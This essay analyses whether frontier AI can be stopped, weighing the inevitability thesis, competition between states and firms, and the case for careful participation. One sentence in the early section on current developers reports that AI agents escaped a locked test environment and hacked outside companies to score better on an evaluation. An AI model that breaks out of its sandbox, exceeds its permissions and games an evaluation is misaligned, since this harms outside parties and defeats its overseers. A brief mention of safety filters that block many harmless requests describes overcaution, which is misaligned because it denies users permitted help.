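# Can moral argument make AI safe, or will capable AI be built regardless?

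## What the dispute is about

A small number of companies build frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time, and people disagree about whether anyone could make those companies stop. Some hold that large firms and states will develop highly capable AI whatever anyone argues, so safety work has to take that as given. Others hold that laws, treaties, professional norms or public pressure can stop, slow or change the technology. The answer matters to anyone who wants to act on their worries about AI. Campaigning for a ban is wasted effort if no ban can work, and taking a job at an AI company is harder to justify if outsiders could have stopped the company.

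In late 2026, leaders of two companies that build AI called for restraint. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve their models more slowly. Anthropic released a new model ten days later and two more in November, as a hostile blogger noted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In the same text, they called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

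These statements may be sincere. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, says that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does better if all hold back, yet each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do. Dave Karpf (2026) offers a less generous reading in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its head asked for a slower one. On either reading, neither a chief executive's call for a slowdown nor a company's decision to carry on building shows whether a slowdown is possible.

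As of December 2026, the main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, Amodei estimates that American companies are a few months apart and six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, rarely more in either case. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. An Anthropic model has found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In July, according to Axios, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on an evaluation. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified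 tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI.

### Four claims in one phrase

"AI cannot be stopped" can mean at least four things:

1. Someone will build highly capable AI eventually.
2. Today's leading firms will build it soon.
3. Nothing anyone does will change when it arrives.
4. Nothing anyone does will change what form it takes.

People move between these four claims without noticing, and often use evidence for one to support another. The claim about eventual arrival is the safest, partly because nothing that happens in the next ten years could refute it, since a country or company that abstains now could still build capable AI later. The claim about today's leading firms is much easier to refute. A law, a war or a collapse in funding could prove it false without refuting the claim about eventual arrival. A change of mind could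 do the same, as Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But Anthropic also argued in June, according to Quartz, that one laboratory pausing alone would only change who leads.

Someone who accepts that capable AI is coming may still care a great deal about when it arrives. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that the course of technology is more or less fixed, but even they allow that bans can delay it. The value of a delay depends on how people use the time. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment (getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also says that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that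 time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

"Form" covers which safeguards a system has, how far its developers can inspect what it is doing, whether it assists workers or replaces them, who controls it, and whether defences arrive before the weapons they are meant to stop. In a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) took the view that the size of the risk depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. He rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster.

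Once engineers knew how to generate electricity, industrial societies were almost certain to produce a great deal of it, and it is hard to imagine a campaign that could have prevented this. But how they would produce it was still open. For a long time most of it came from fossil fuels, because the alternatives cost too much. *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago's 2025 reply to Barnett and colleagues, describes how governments subsidised renewable energy and investors funded it until it could match fossil fuels on cost. These decisions affected where the power came from and how much pollution it caused. Drago counts this as differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones to change the order in which they arrive.

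The example proves that one claim can be true while the other is false, but not that this is so for AI. Solar panels and coal plants both produce electricity, so once the price of solar fell, buyers had little reason to refuse the cleaner source. A safer AI system that did less than its rivals would need a law or a subsidy to stay on the market. Drago himself adds that industrial societies had a long time between the first factories and catastrophic climate change, whereas AI that replaces workers could remove the customers for AI that assists them before the assistive AI has matured.

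The word "anyone" is also ambiguous, because it can mean each actor separately or all of them together. If every frontier company and every government decided to stop, the technology would not get built. The inevitability thesis, the claim that capable AI will arrive whatever particular people, firms or governments choose, is most plausible when they choose separately. It is a much weaker guide to what they could do together. According to Quartz, Anthropic's conditions for a credible slowdown are that several well-funded laboratories in several countries stop on the same terms, and that each can verify that the others have stopped. Much of the dispute is about whether the means of verification exist or could exist in time.

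### Technological determinism

The inevitability thesis has an academic precursor in technological determinism, the theory that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars usually trace the term to the American economist and sociologist Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929). Most historians of technology reject the theory, and since the 1980s a rival school, the social shaping of technology, has studied the choices behind the design of particular machines and the direction of research. Both camps may be right at different scales. The path of technology looks fixed over centuries and across the whole world, because societies that refuse a powerful tool lose out in military and economic competition, but it looks open over a decade inside one firm or ministry. The historian Thomas P. Hughes added that people can change a young technology more easily than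 one around which money, jobs and habits have already grown.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025), two scholars of government at Georgetown University, looked for these assumptions in forecasts about AI. They distinguish forecasters who think it certain that AI will transform society from those who think it likely. They argue that certainty requires a belief about history, that technical progress will keep accelerating as it has, and that this belief cannot come from expertise in present-day AI systems. When they wrote, in January 2025, economists and philosophers could still argue at length that AI might fizzle out. Progress since then has made that position much harder to defend. Their argument against certainty still holds, though, because two more years of the same trend do not prove that it will continue.

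### Prediction and prescription

Even if the forecast is right and someone will build highly capable AI, that does not settle what anyone should do. People who accept the forecast might work on defences, join a developer to make its product safer, try to speed up development, or fight for every year of delay.

In his November essay, Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". These two claims need different support. Feasibility depends on what rivals do and whether a stop can be verified and enforced, while desirability depends on how much good AI will do, how dangerous it is, and how bad it would be for an authoritarian state to build capable AI first. A campaigner can therefore want a ban but doubt that it will happen, and an investor can fear a ban because it seems feasible.

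The argument from "it will be built" to "so we should build it" needs an extra premise, that the world goes better if this particular builder takes part. Barnett and colleagues, who run a company that aims to automate all work, support that premise by arguing that automation will do so much good that it should come sooner. Drago objects that talk of inevitability serves as an excuse for the builder, and that people who truly thought the outcome was fixed would not need to recruit engineers to bring it about. His second point seems unconvincing, because someone can be sure that a technology is coming and still want it earlier, or want to own it when it comes. The point about excuses is stronger, because a person who hastens a harmful event bears some responsibility for doing so, even if the event would have happened later anyway.

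Opponents of AI development can make the opposite mistake and treat the badness of an outcome as a reason to think it preventable.

Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. Fisher and Severini argue that companies and governments that believe human-level AI is coming feel strong pressure to build it first, and that if it does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This is a reason to be careful about announcing that nothing can be done, but it doesn't make the forecast false. If the belief is already widespread among the people with the money, and nobody can persuade them otherwise, then the race is real regardless of how it started.

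### Ways of changing what developers do

Moral persuasion means trying to change what developers or governments do by argument, appeal to conscience, protest or resignation, without legal force. It can work on a firm by convincing the few people who make the decisions, or by making valued staff unwilling to stay. It works on a government through officials and voters. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety called on the frontier laboratories to agree among themselves on a slower pace. These lawmakers could legislate in their own states, but here they relied on persuasion. The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had only persuasion to work with, and they used it to seek state action, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. Much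 persuasion about AI similarly depends for its success on somebody else later using the force of law.

A safety ideology is a shared set of beliefs about AI risk, written into a company's mission, charter or culture, that is meant to guide the company's conduct. It is supposed to affect who joins, what managers reward, and what employees can cite to managers when a decision contradicts it. Anthropic's version also holds that if one company shows that careful development makes money, competitors will have a commercial reason to copy it, which Amodei calls a "race to the top." Such beliefs reach governments indirectly, through executives who present them in Washington.

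A norm is a shared expectation about acceptable conduct, which people enforce through reputation and conscience as well as law. A scientist who breaks one loses standing with colleagues, and a state may lose allies. The physicist Oh Se-jung, writing in the *Korea JoongAng Daily* in September 2026, recalls the biologists who voluntarily halted some genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s and then agreed on guidelines that many laboratories still follow. He doubts that AI companies could do the same, because genetic engineering had little commercial value then and AI has an enormous amount now.

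A ban makes AI development above some level illegal. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. More than 50,000 people had signed the call by the time the AI Safety Newsletter reported it. A ban deters firms through penalties and also removes their fear of losing to competitors under the same law. No court or police force has comparable power over states, so a ban between them has to be an agreement that each side expects the others to keep. In September 2026 neither of the two most important governments wanted a ban. The Trump administration said that slowing down would let China catch up, and Beijing, Oh writes, denounced the idea as a Cold War-style attempt to preserve American dominance.

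Governance is the broadest of these terms. It covers laws, technical standards, inspections, liability for harm, subsidies and international agreements, and a ban is only its bluntest form. Karpf says regulation works by changing which uses of a technology are profitable. Pacing is governance that deliberately slows gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Amodei stresses that it does not mean halting training. His plan would first place outside evaluators in each company with employee-like access, then have companies in democratic countries coordinate, and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic can take the first step alone and has committed to it. Some of the coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support, and the agreement with authoritarian governments depends on verification.

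### Four positions

Realists argue that safety policy should assume capable AI will arrive, because competition defeats moral appeals and bans. The participation argument is that a careful developer should build dangerous AI because less careful ones would otherwise lead. Supporters of prohibition hold that superintelligence is too dangerous for anyone to build under present conditions, and that governments can and should forbid it. Supporters of governance hold that rules and norms can change how fast AI develops and what form it takes, even if nobody can prevent it.

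Some people combine these positions. Amodei makes the participation argument and also asks Congress for binding rules. A supporter of prohibition may back weaker rules as a first step, and a realist may welcome any rule that holds up under competition.

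## The case that capable AI will be built whatever anyone argues

The fullest recent argument for the inevitability thesis is the essay by Barnett and colleagues, who run the company Mechanize. They wrote it to counter the hope that firms might build AI that helps workers but stop short of AI that replaces them. They think somebody is bound to build AI that replaces workers because it will be so much more useful, and that the only choice left is whether to speed this up or wait for others to do it. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers may delay the water but cannot keep it from reaching the valley floor.

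The argument has five steps:

1. Every technology depends on earlier ones, and this limits the order in which technologies can arrive.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people make it independently.
3. Societies that have had no contact end up with much the same technologies, because a problem often has only one efficient solution.
4. A society can hold back a technology if it has a good substitute, but it cannot hold back one that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.
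5. AI offers such advantages in almost every kind of work, and nothing else can take its place.

The essay concludes that humanity will build AI able to do all human work and that bans can only postpone it. This conclusion depends mostly on the claims about substitutes and advantage, since someone could accept everything the essay says about inventors and still think that governments can refuse an invention.

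### Simultaneous invention

Technologies depend on one another. People had to learn to grind lenses before they could make a telescope. Drago accepts this but points out that people still have plenty of choice among technologies whose prerequisites already exist. Nothing about computers, for instance, required engineers to develop tools for attacking them before tools for defending them.

Different people have made the same invention at almost the same time, which is evidence that inventions follow quickly once they become possible. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876 Alexander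 Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice that a patent application would follow, for an almost identical design. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once needed a special explanation.

These cases show that the world could have had the telephone without Bell. They are much weaker evidence that the world could not have refused it, because nobody was trying to. Bell and Gray worked under a patent system in which whoever got there first could make a fortune. Evidence about whether a society can withhold a technology has to come from societies that tried. Merton's count of how many people made each discovery also covers only discoveries that somebody made. It omits inventions that were within reach but that nobody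 pursued, because they left no patent filings.

Barnett and colleagues could answer that multiple discovery still affects what a ban would have to achieve. If anyone with the right equipment can make an invention, a government has to stop everyone who has the equipment, rather than a single genius. This seems right, but the strength of the argument depends on how many people have the equipment. Only a few companies can currently afford to train a frontier model, which should make frontier AI easier to withhold than the telephone would have been.

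In a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued that the timing of AI breakthroughs depends largely on the price of computing. Researchers had the basic method for training neural networks (adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors) long before computing was cheap enough to make it useful. Once computing is cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, so a breakthrough that could not have come much earlier is also unlikely to come much later. A ban on AI would therefore have to cover more people each year as the price of computing fell.

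The authors' example from AI is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power for such a model first existed around 2020. Drago reads the same history as a series of choices. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret would have been more profitable. Wealthy donors gave OpenAI a billion dollars while it was a nonprofit and expected no return. OpenAI released ChatGPT even though most people at the company did not think it would succeed. Drago believes such decisions brought general AI decades closer, and notes that experts' forecasts of the time remaining have shrunk tenfold since 2020. But shorter forecasts may only show that the experts had been wrong. The decisions clearly affected which companies lead, and they probably moved the date by some years. A shift of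 decades is hard to believe if Dafoe is right about the price of computing, because somebody else would soon have tried the same things.

### The wheel in Mesoamerica

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed apart from his own for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs, like the Spanish, irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out streets in grids around public squares, used money and the number zero, and lived under a monarch with a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues take this as a sign that societies have little freedom in how they develop. They find the same pattern in biology, where vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) separately evolved camera-like eyes.

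They also list the wheel among the things that distant civilisations invented independently, and Drago focuses on this example. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. They did have roads. The Maya built raised causeways paved with lime cement, and one at Cobá, in the Yucatán, ran almost straight for more than sixty miles. Some historians explain the absence of carts by the absence of animals to pull them. Drago is not persuaded, because people can push a handcart or a wheelbarrow, and because the Incas, further south, had llamas but used them as pack animals. He adds that the ancient Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC and that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

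The wheel fits the essay's claim about invention fairly well, since Mesoamericans invented it without help from Europe or Asia. It does not fit the claim about use. This may offer little reassurance about AI, because a company that has paid to train a model has a strong reason to sell it, whereas a maker of wheeled toys had no such reason to build a cart.

The authors could reply that the wheel was of little use in a country without draught animals, and that it eventually came into wide use there anyway. Drago anticipates the second reply and says that it makes the thesis unfalsifiable, because a defender can call any gap, however long, a delay. The cart also came to Mexico from abroad, and the spread of a technology from one society to another does not prove that every society would have invented it.

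His criticism seriously weakens the essay's boldest claim, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way. Whole civilisations rose and fell without carts, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Without it, the essay could still argue that somebody will build highly capable AI, but it would be harder to argue that the form of AI is fixed and that nobody can choose assistants over replacements.

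### Technologies without a substitute

Drago also complains that the essay's thesis narrows as it goes on. It begins with technologies in general, which supposedly appear almost by themselves once conditions allow, and ends with those that offer a decisive advantage. On the narrower view, governments could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas also supplied energy, but many countries built nuclear weapons because they had no comparable substitute. Barnett and colleagues say that printing and encryption spread despite official efforts to control them, and that human cloning is a real exception only because its benefits would take decades or even centuries to appear.

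Limiting the claim to decisive technologies is reasonable if anyone can tell which technologies are decisive before seeing which ones people adopt. Drago suspects that the authors cannot, and that they call a technology decisive if a society builds it and unimportant if it doesn't. This is partly unfair, because their point about cloning does not depend on hindsight. Anyone could have pointed out before the first bans that a cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other.

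A version of the claim that could be tested against history is roughly that no technology has stayed unbuilt for long when governments or generals expected at the time that it would quickly bring a large advantage, were able to build it, and had no good substitute. Drago's objection does not apply to this version. AI clearly meets these conditions, since governments and companies already say that whoever leads in AI will have a large advantage.

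The remaining claim is that nothing can substitute for AI, which the essay illustrates with housework. Someone with a vacuum cleaner can clean only the room they are standing in, while a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. The authors think the same holds for almost every job, so a nation without AI would soon fall far behind the rest of the world.

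This is persuasive if the choice is between AI and no AI, but people rarely face that choice. A government considering a limit on AI today is deciding whether to let companies train the next, more capable model, and the obvious substitute is the model they already have. A ban on superintelligence would leave hospitals and factories with every system built up to that point. Drago suggests another substitute, systems that far exceed human ability in only one field, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The authors would presumably answer that these are poor substitutes because the gap between this year's model and next year's is very valuable. That is certainly true in a race, but if all the competitors stopped at the same point, they would give up future growth without any of them falling behind. The essay discusses only the case where one nation abstains while others continue.

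Drago also argues that the very few people who can advance the frontier have power over what companies build. He cites a researcher who turned down a billion dollars from Meta, which then reportedly had to add another five hundred million. This was a fair point in 2025, but it has since weakened because AI companies now hand much of their programming to their own models, and a researcher who withholds labour loses bargaining power each time a model learns another part of the job.

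### Bostrom's conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a more careful version of the same idea in *The Future of Humanity*. His technological completion conjecture is that if efforts at scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A possible technology here is one that the laws of physics and the available materials allow.

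His reasoning does not depend on anyone wanting a particular technology very much. If researchers neglect a capability, progress continues in other areas until they reach it indirectly, or until instruments and understanding have improved so much that it takes very little effort. A law against training large models would therefore become harder to maintain even if everybody obeyed it, because better chips and mathematics would keep making such training easier.

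Bostrom does not treat the conjecture as certain. It would be false if some possible technology were so difficult that no amount of work could produce it. It would also be false if science continued but people never developed something important that they could have, as would happen under a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence. The conjecture also applies only if research continues, and a catastrophe or general collapse could end research.

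Bostrom allows that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might come at another time and place, or there might be only a slow trickle of inventions. He also says that funding decisions can bring some capabilities forward, that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, and that having a capability does not mean using it. So the conjecture supports the claim that someone will build highly capable AI eventually, but it doesn't settle whether that happens in 2028 or 2128, and a campaigner who wants a twenty-year delay can accept it in full.

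### Competition as a filter

Barnett and colleagues mostly assert that nations which refuse a powerful technology fall behind. Before he joined Google DeepMind, Dafoe tried to explain how this happens in his academic research on technological determinism. He told 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition forces people to adopt technologies. This was his reply to a saying among historians that technology opens a door but forces nobody through it.

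The mechanism resembles natural selection. A small group can adopt or ignore a new tool as it likes. But if it wants its way of life to last and spread, it needs resources, and it eventually meets other groups that want the same ones. Once one group uses the tool to gain an advantage, the others have to adopt it too or lose ground, so the tool can spread even if nobody wants that result. Dafoe calls this military–economic adaptationism, and he thinks it explains why the long-run pattern looks so regular even though each decision looks free up close.

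Dafoe's main case is Japan. In his telling, the shoguns who ruled the country from the early seventeenth century gathered its gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill died out. This lasted about two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships to demand trade, and demonstrated his cannon. The Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships when he came back, and he said he would bring more. After some fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Historians dispute how completely Japan had given up guns, but this doesn't affect Dafoe's point about timing, which is that the Japanese could live as they chose only until a stronger outsider decided otherwise.

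The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that Japan had this freedom because it was an island, and that a people on the Asian steppe would have had to keep up with its neighbours. How long a society can abstain therefore depends on how near its rivals are and how fast they are advancing. Amodei estimates that the United States leads China by six to twelve months, so if the United States stopped alone, China would catch up in that time.

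Dafoe names some of the theory's limits. Wars have become rarer and the world now shares much more of its culture, and both changes may weaken the filter. The theory also allows for restraint. If competition drives nations to adopt dangerous technologies, an agreement that reduces competition gives them more choice. Dafoe says in the same interview that if humanity could coordinate globally, it could use AI only as far as was safe, even without fully solving the problem of making AI do what people intend.

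### Whether the belief helps to make itself true

Competition usually works through fear of losing, long before anybody has lost. Dafoe compares this to a wind tunnel, where aircraft designers test a model of a wing instead of building a hundred planes and watching them crash. Governments likewise imagine what would happen if they fell behind, and act on that. He admits that this makes his theory hard to test, because a critic can always attribute governments' actions to an ideology of military or commercial greatness instead.

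Fisher and Severini argue that belief in an AI race adds to the pressure to win it. They trace the idea to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. In 1983 Vinge declared that a technological singularity, a point beyond which human affairs could not go on as we know them, was certain to come, and that how it came was not important. Ten years later, in a paper for NASA, he added that people had so much to gain from building superintelligent machines that they would stop at nothing to be first. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to hurry and to expect others to hurry too.

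The belief may also have influenced evidence that looked neutral. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which many people in the technology industry read, Bostrom set aside the arguments of Vinge and his followers and relied on surveys of experts, who expected human-level machine intelligence by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of these experts had already absorbed the view Bostrom was trying to avoid. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised, and only 31% of those approached in the more recent survey replied. This criticism of the surveys is fair, but it does not show that the respondents were too confident, and progress since then has made their estimate look too late.

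The belief that capable AI is inevitable may have helped start the race to build it, but the race could now continue without that belief. A bank run, by contrast, can be purely self-fulfilling, because a sound bank fails only when its depositors fear it will and withdraw their money. A race like that would end as soon as the competitors stopped believing in it. The AI race may have been close to that ten years ago, when AI earned little and its value was mostly a forecast. It is much less so now, because models write software and find security flaws that people miss, and a firm or an army that goes without them gives up a real advantage.

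Fisher and Severini analysed books and essays, so they could not observe the belief influencing anyone's decisions. Rachel Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, came closer by studying six hearings on AI held by a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, in which 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped passages by theme and noted the assumptions that speakers shared. Industry witnesses often made three assumptions, which senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies advance the country's values and interests by building it.

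Leach gives examples of people treating the development of AI as inevitable. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Sam Altman spoke as if OpenAI could only release its technology gradually or build something extremely powerful in secret and release it all at once. Leach's main example is Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee. He acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause in AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Two of the witnesses at that hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause. Leach concludes that Blumenthal ruled out laws that would slow AI or meaningfully shape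 it because he saw its development as inevitable.

A study like Leach's can show what people said and which ideas they had in common, but not that the industry's testimony changed senators' minds. To show that, Leach would have needed to know what the senators thought beforehand, or to compare them with senators who had not heard the testimony. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not pick up the phrase from Dally's testimony. Blumenthal may have given up on a pause because he had watched the companies compete. And a senator who complains about a shortage of law enforcers seems to want rules, even if he thinks a pause is hopeless.

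The paper also has smaller weaknesses. Leach did the coding alone and offers representative quotations without saying how common each theme was. Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses and classes eight of them simply as technology industry. Leach also assumes that AI will never live up to what the industry promises. Models have improved so much since the hearings that this now looks like a mistake, and it affects the argument because witnesses who predicted rapid progress may simply have been right.

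Leach is still right that the industry told senators both that nobody could stop AI and that heavy regulation would stifle it. These claims are compatible only if they are about different things. Perhaps the world will get AI whatever Congress does, but heavy regulation could make American companies lose their lead. In that case, the industry was arguing about who would build AI, which is a much weaker reason to give up on regulating it.

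### Wishful thinking on the other side

People can also disbelieve in inevitability because they would like it to be false. Drago writes openly that building a better kind of AI will require people to believe it is possible, and that he is answering Mechanize to inspire some of that belief. He also co-founded Workshop Labs, which is working on AI models aligned to individual users, so he has a commercial stake in his conclusion, as Barnett and colleagues do in theirs. None of this makes him wrong, but neither hope nor despair is good evidence about what is inevitable.

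In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested to Dafoe that scholars who reject determinism might be reacting to its use as an excuse. Dafoe agreed that critics often argue along these lines, including about AI. They worry that treating AI as certain to arrive leaves citizens unable to imagine alternatives. Dafoe answered that reformers need an accurate picture of what they can change, because parts of the system will resist as hard as they push. Someone who spends ten years on a ban that rivals were never going to accept could have spent that time working on defences. Dafoe now works for one of the companies that reformers want to restrain, and his advice suits its interests, but he formed his view of competition long before he took the job.

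People may miss a chance to slow AI down if they wrongly believe it is unstoppable, or be unprepared for it if they wrongly believe they can stop it. A change of belief also matters much more in some people than in others. Convincing policymakers in Washington and Beijing that the AI race can end might alter it, whereas convincing a campaigner in London would not by itself.

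## The case for building it carefully because others will build it anyway

Someone who expects capable AI to arrive regardless still has to decide whether to help build it. Anthropic's founders chose to, and gave safety as their reason. Amodei writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", and that building it too fast is reckless. He calls Anthropic's course a "middle way", in which the company builds carefully and, by succeeding commercially, gets AI companies to compete on safety.

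Amodei's father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. On that view, abstaining would lead to deaths even if nobody else were building AI. The participation argument concerns a different reason for building it, the fear that someone worse would take the lead. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described his former colleagues' thinking in a post quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026): "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

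Another reason to build frontier models is that safety researchers need them to work on, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Some dangers may arise only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic acknowledged that this need could lead a safety company to speed up the technology it feared. It said it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began releasing Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

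Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean that competitors come to copy Anthropic's precautions, not that developers race to finish safe AI before somebody finishes unsafe AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his description of how this works in hiring in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

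### What has to be true

The argument has four premises:

1. The firm is replaceable, so if it stayed out, others would build much the same systems at much the same time.
2. It is more careful than those others.
3. Its example spreads to them.
4. Its entry does not speed up the race much.

This argument works only if a firm's rivals would match its pace but not its precautions. The firm achieves nothing by joining them if they would be just as careful, and it brings the danger closer if nobody else would move as fast. It was easier to believe that others would match Anthropic's pace when it was a small company behind OpenAI. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, now expects other developers to struggle to catch up with the two companies.

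Some evidence suggests that Anthropic is more careful. In October 2026 Amodei answered criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, by listing decisions that had cost the company money. Mowshowitz reprints the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had its first models of the powerful Mythos class in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei thinks the delay used up a significant part of a lead of several months. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

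But being more careful than rivals lowers the risk only if care can solve the problem, and it may not. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that making advanced AI safe might be an unsolvable problem, in which case its job would be to sound the alarm. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote in September that the company was trying its best but had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not on track to find one.

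It is harder to show that the example spreads. After Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would do the same, according to Alberto. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long and mostly hostile assessment, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, is more doubtful, because rival laboratories may have adopted similar safety frameworks in response to similar pressure from regulators. The evaluator pledge is better evidence than the frameworks, because Altman made it so soon after Amodei's essay, but a promise is easy to copy. Amodei's hiring story is also open to Mowshowitz's objection that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice because they think they should.

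Even if the example spreads, Anthropic may not need to be in front. Amodei told Calvin he had learned repeatedly that a company has far more influence on its rivals when its models are among the best. That could justify keeping up with the leaders, but Mowshowitz notes that a company can set an example from second place, and that Amodei admits this.

The premise about speed looks weakest. Calvin's complaints included $500 billion of computing deals, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his call for a slower pace. That may clear him of hypocrisy, but ordinary business is what speeds up a race. He could argue instead that Anthropic's founders were already in the race, having led the training of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. That is a fair point about talent but much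 less convincing about money, because a second successful company gives investors another place to invest and gives the first company a reason to raise more.

Advances at the frontier also help the laboratories behind it. In *2028* (2026), its paper on competition with China, Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories stay close partly through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. US government agencies said in September that Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (units of text) from American models, including versions of Claude, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. If so, each improvement to Claude also improves Chinese models. Anthropic has responded by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control and trying to block distillation, which should reduce the problem but has not ended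 it.

### A break-even calculation

The premises can be put together in a small example. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose that if the careful firm stays out, a careless one will build the first dangerous system in ten years, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the careful firm joins, it has a 40% chance of getting there first, and its system would carry a risk of only 10%. Its rivals copy some of its safeguards, which lowers the risk from their systems to 18%. If the date does not change, the overall risk is

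0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 18% = 14.8%.

Joining has therefore lowered the risk by 5.2 percentage points. But suppose the firm's joining also means the system is built sooner, and each lost year of safety research adds 2 points to the risk, whoever builds it. The two effects cancel out if the system arrives 5.2 ÷ 2 = 2.6 years sooner, and if it arrives earlier than that, joining has raised the risk overall.

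| Invented assumptions | Risk if the date stays the same | Break-even acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 14.8% | 2.6 years |
| Rivals copy nothing | 16.0% | 2.0 years |
| Rivals copy nothing, and the careful firm's own risk is 18% | 19.2% | 0.4 years |
| As above in the first row, but a lost year adds 5 points | 14.8% | About 1 year |

With these numbers, imitation matters less than how careful the firm really is. A firm that is only slightly safer than its rivals can speed up AI development by about five months before it does more harm than good.

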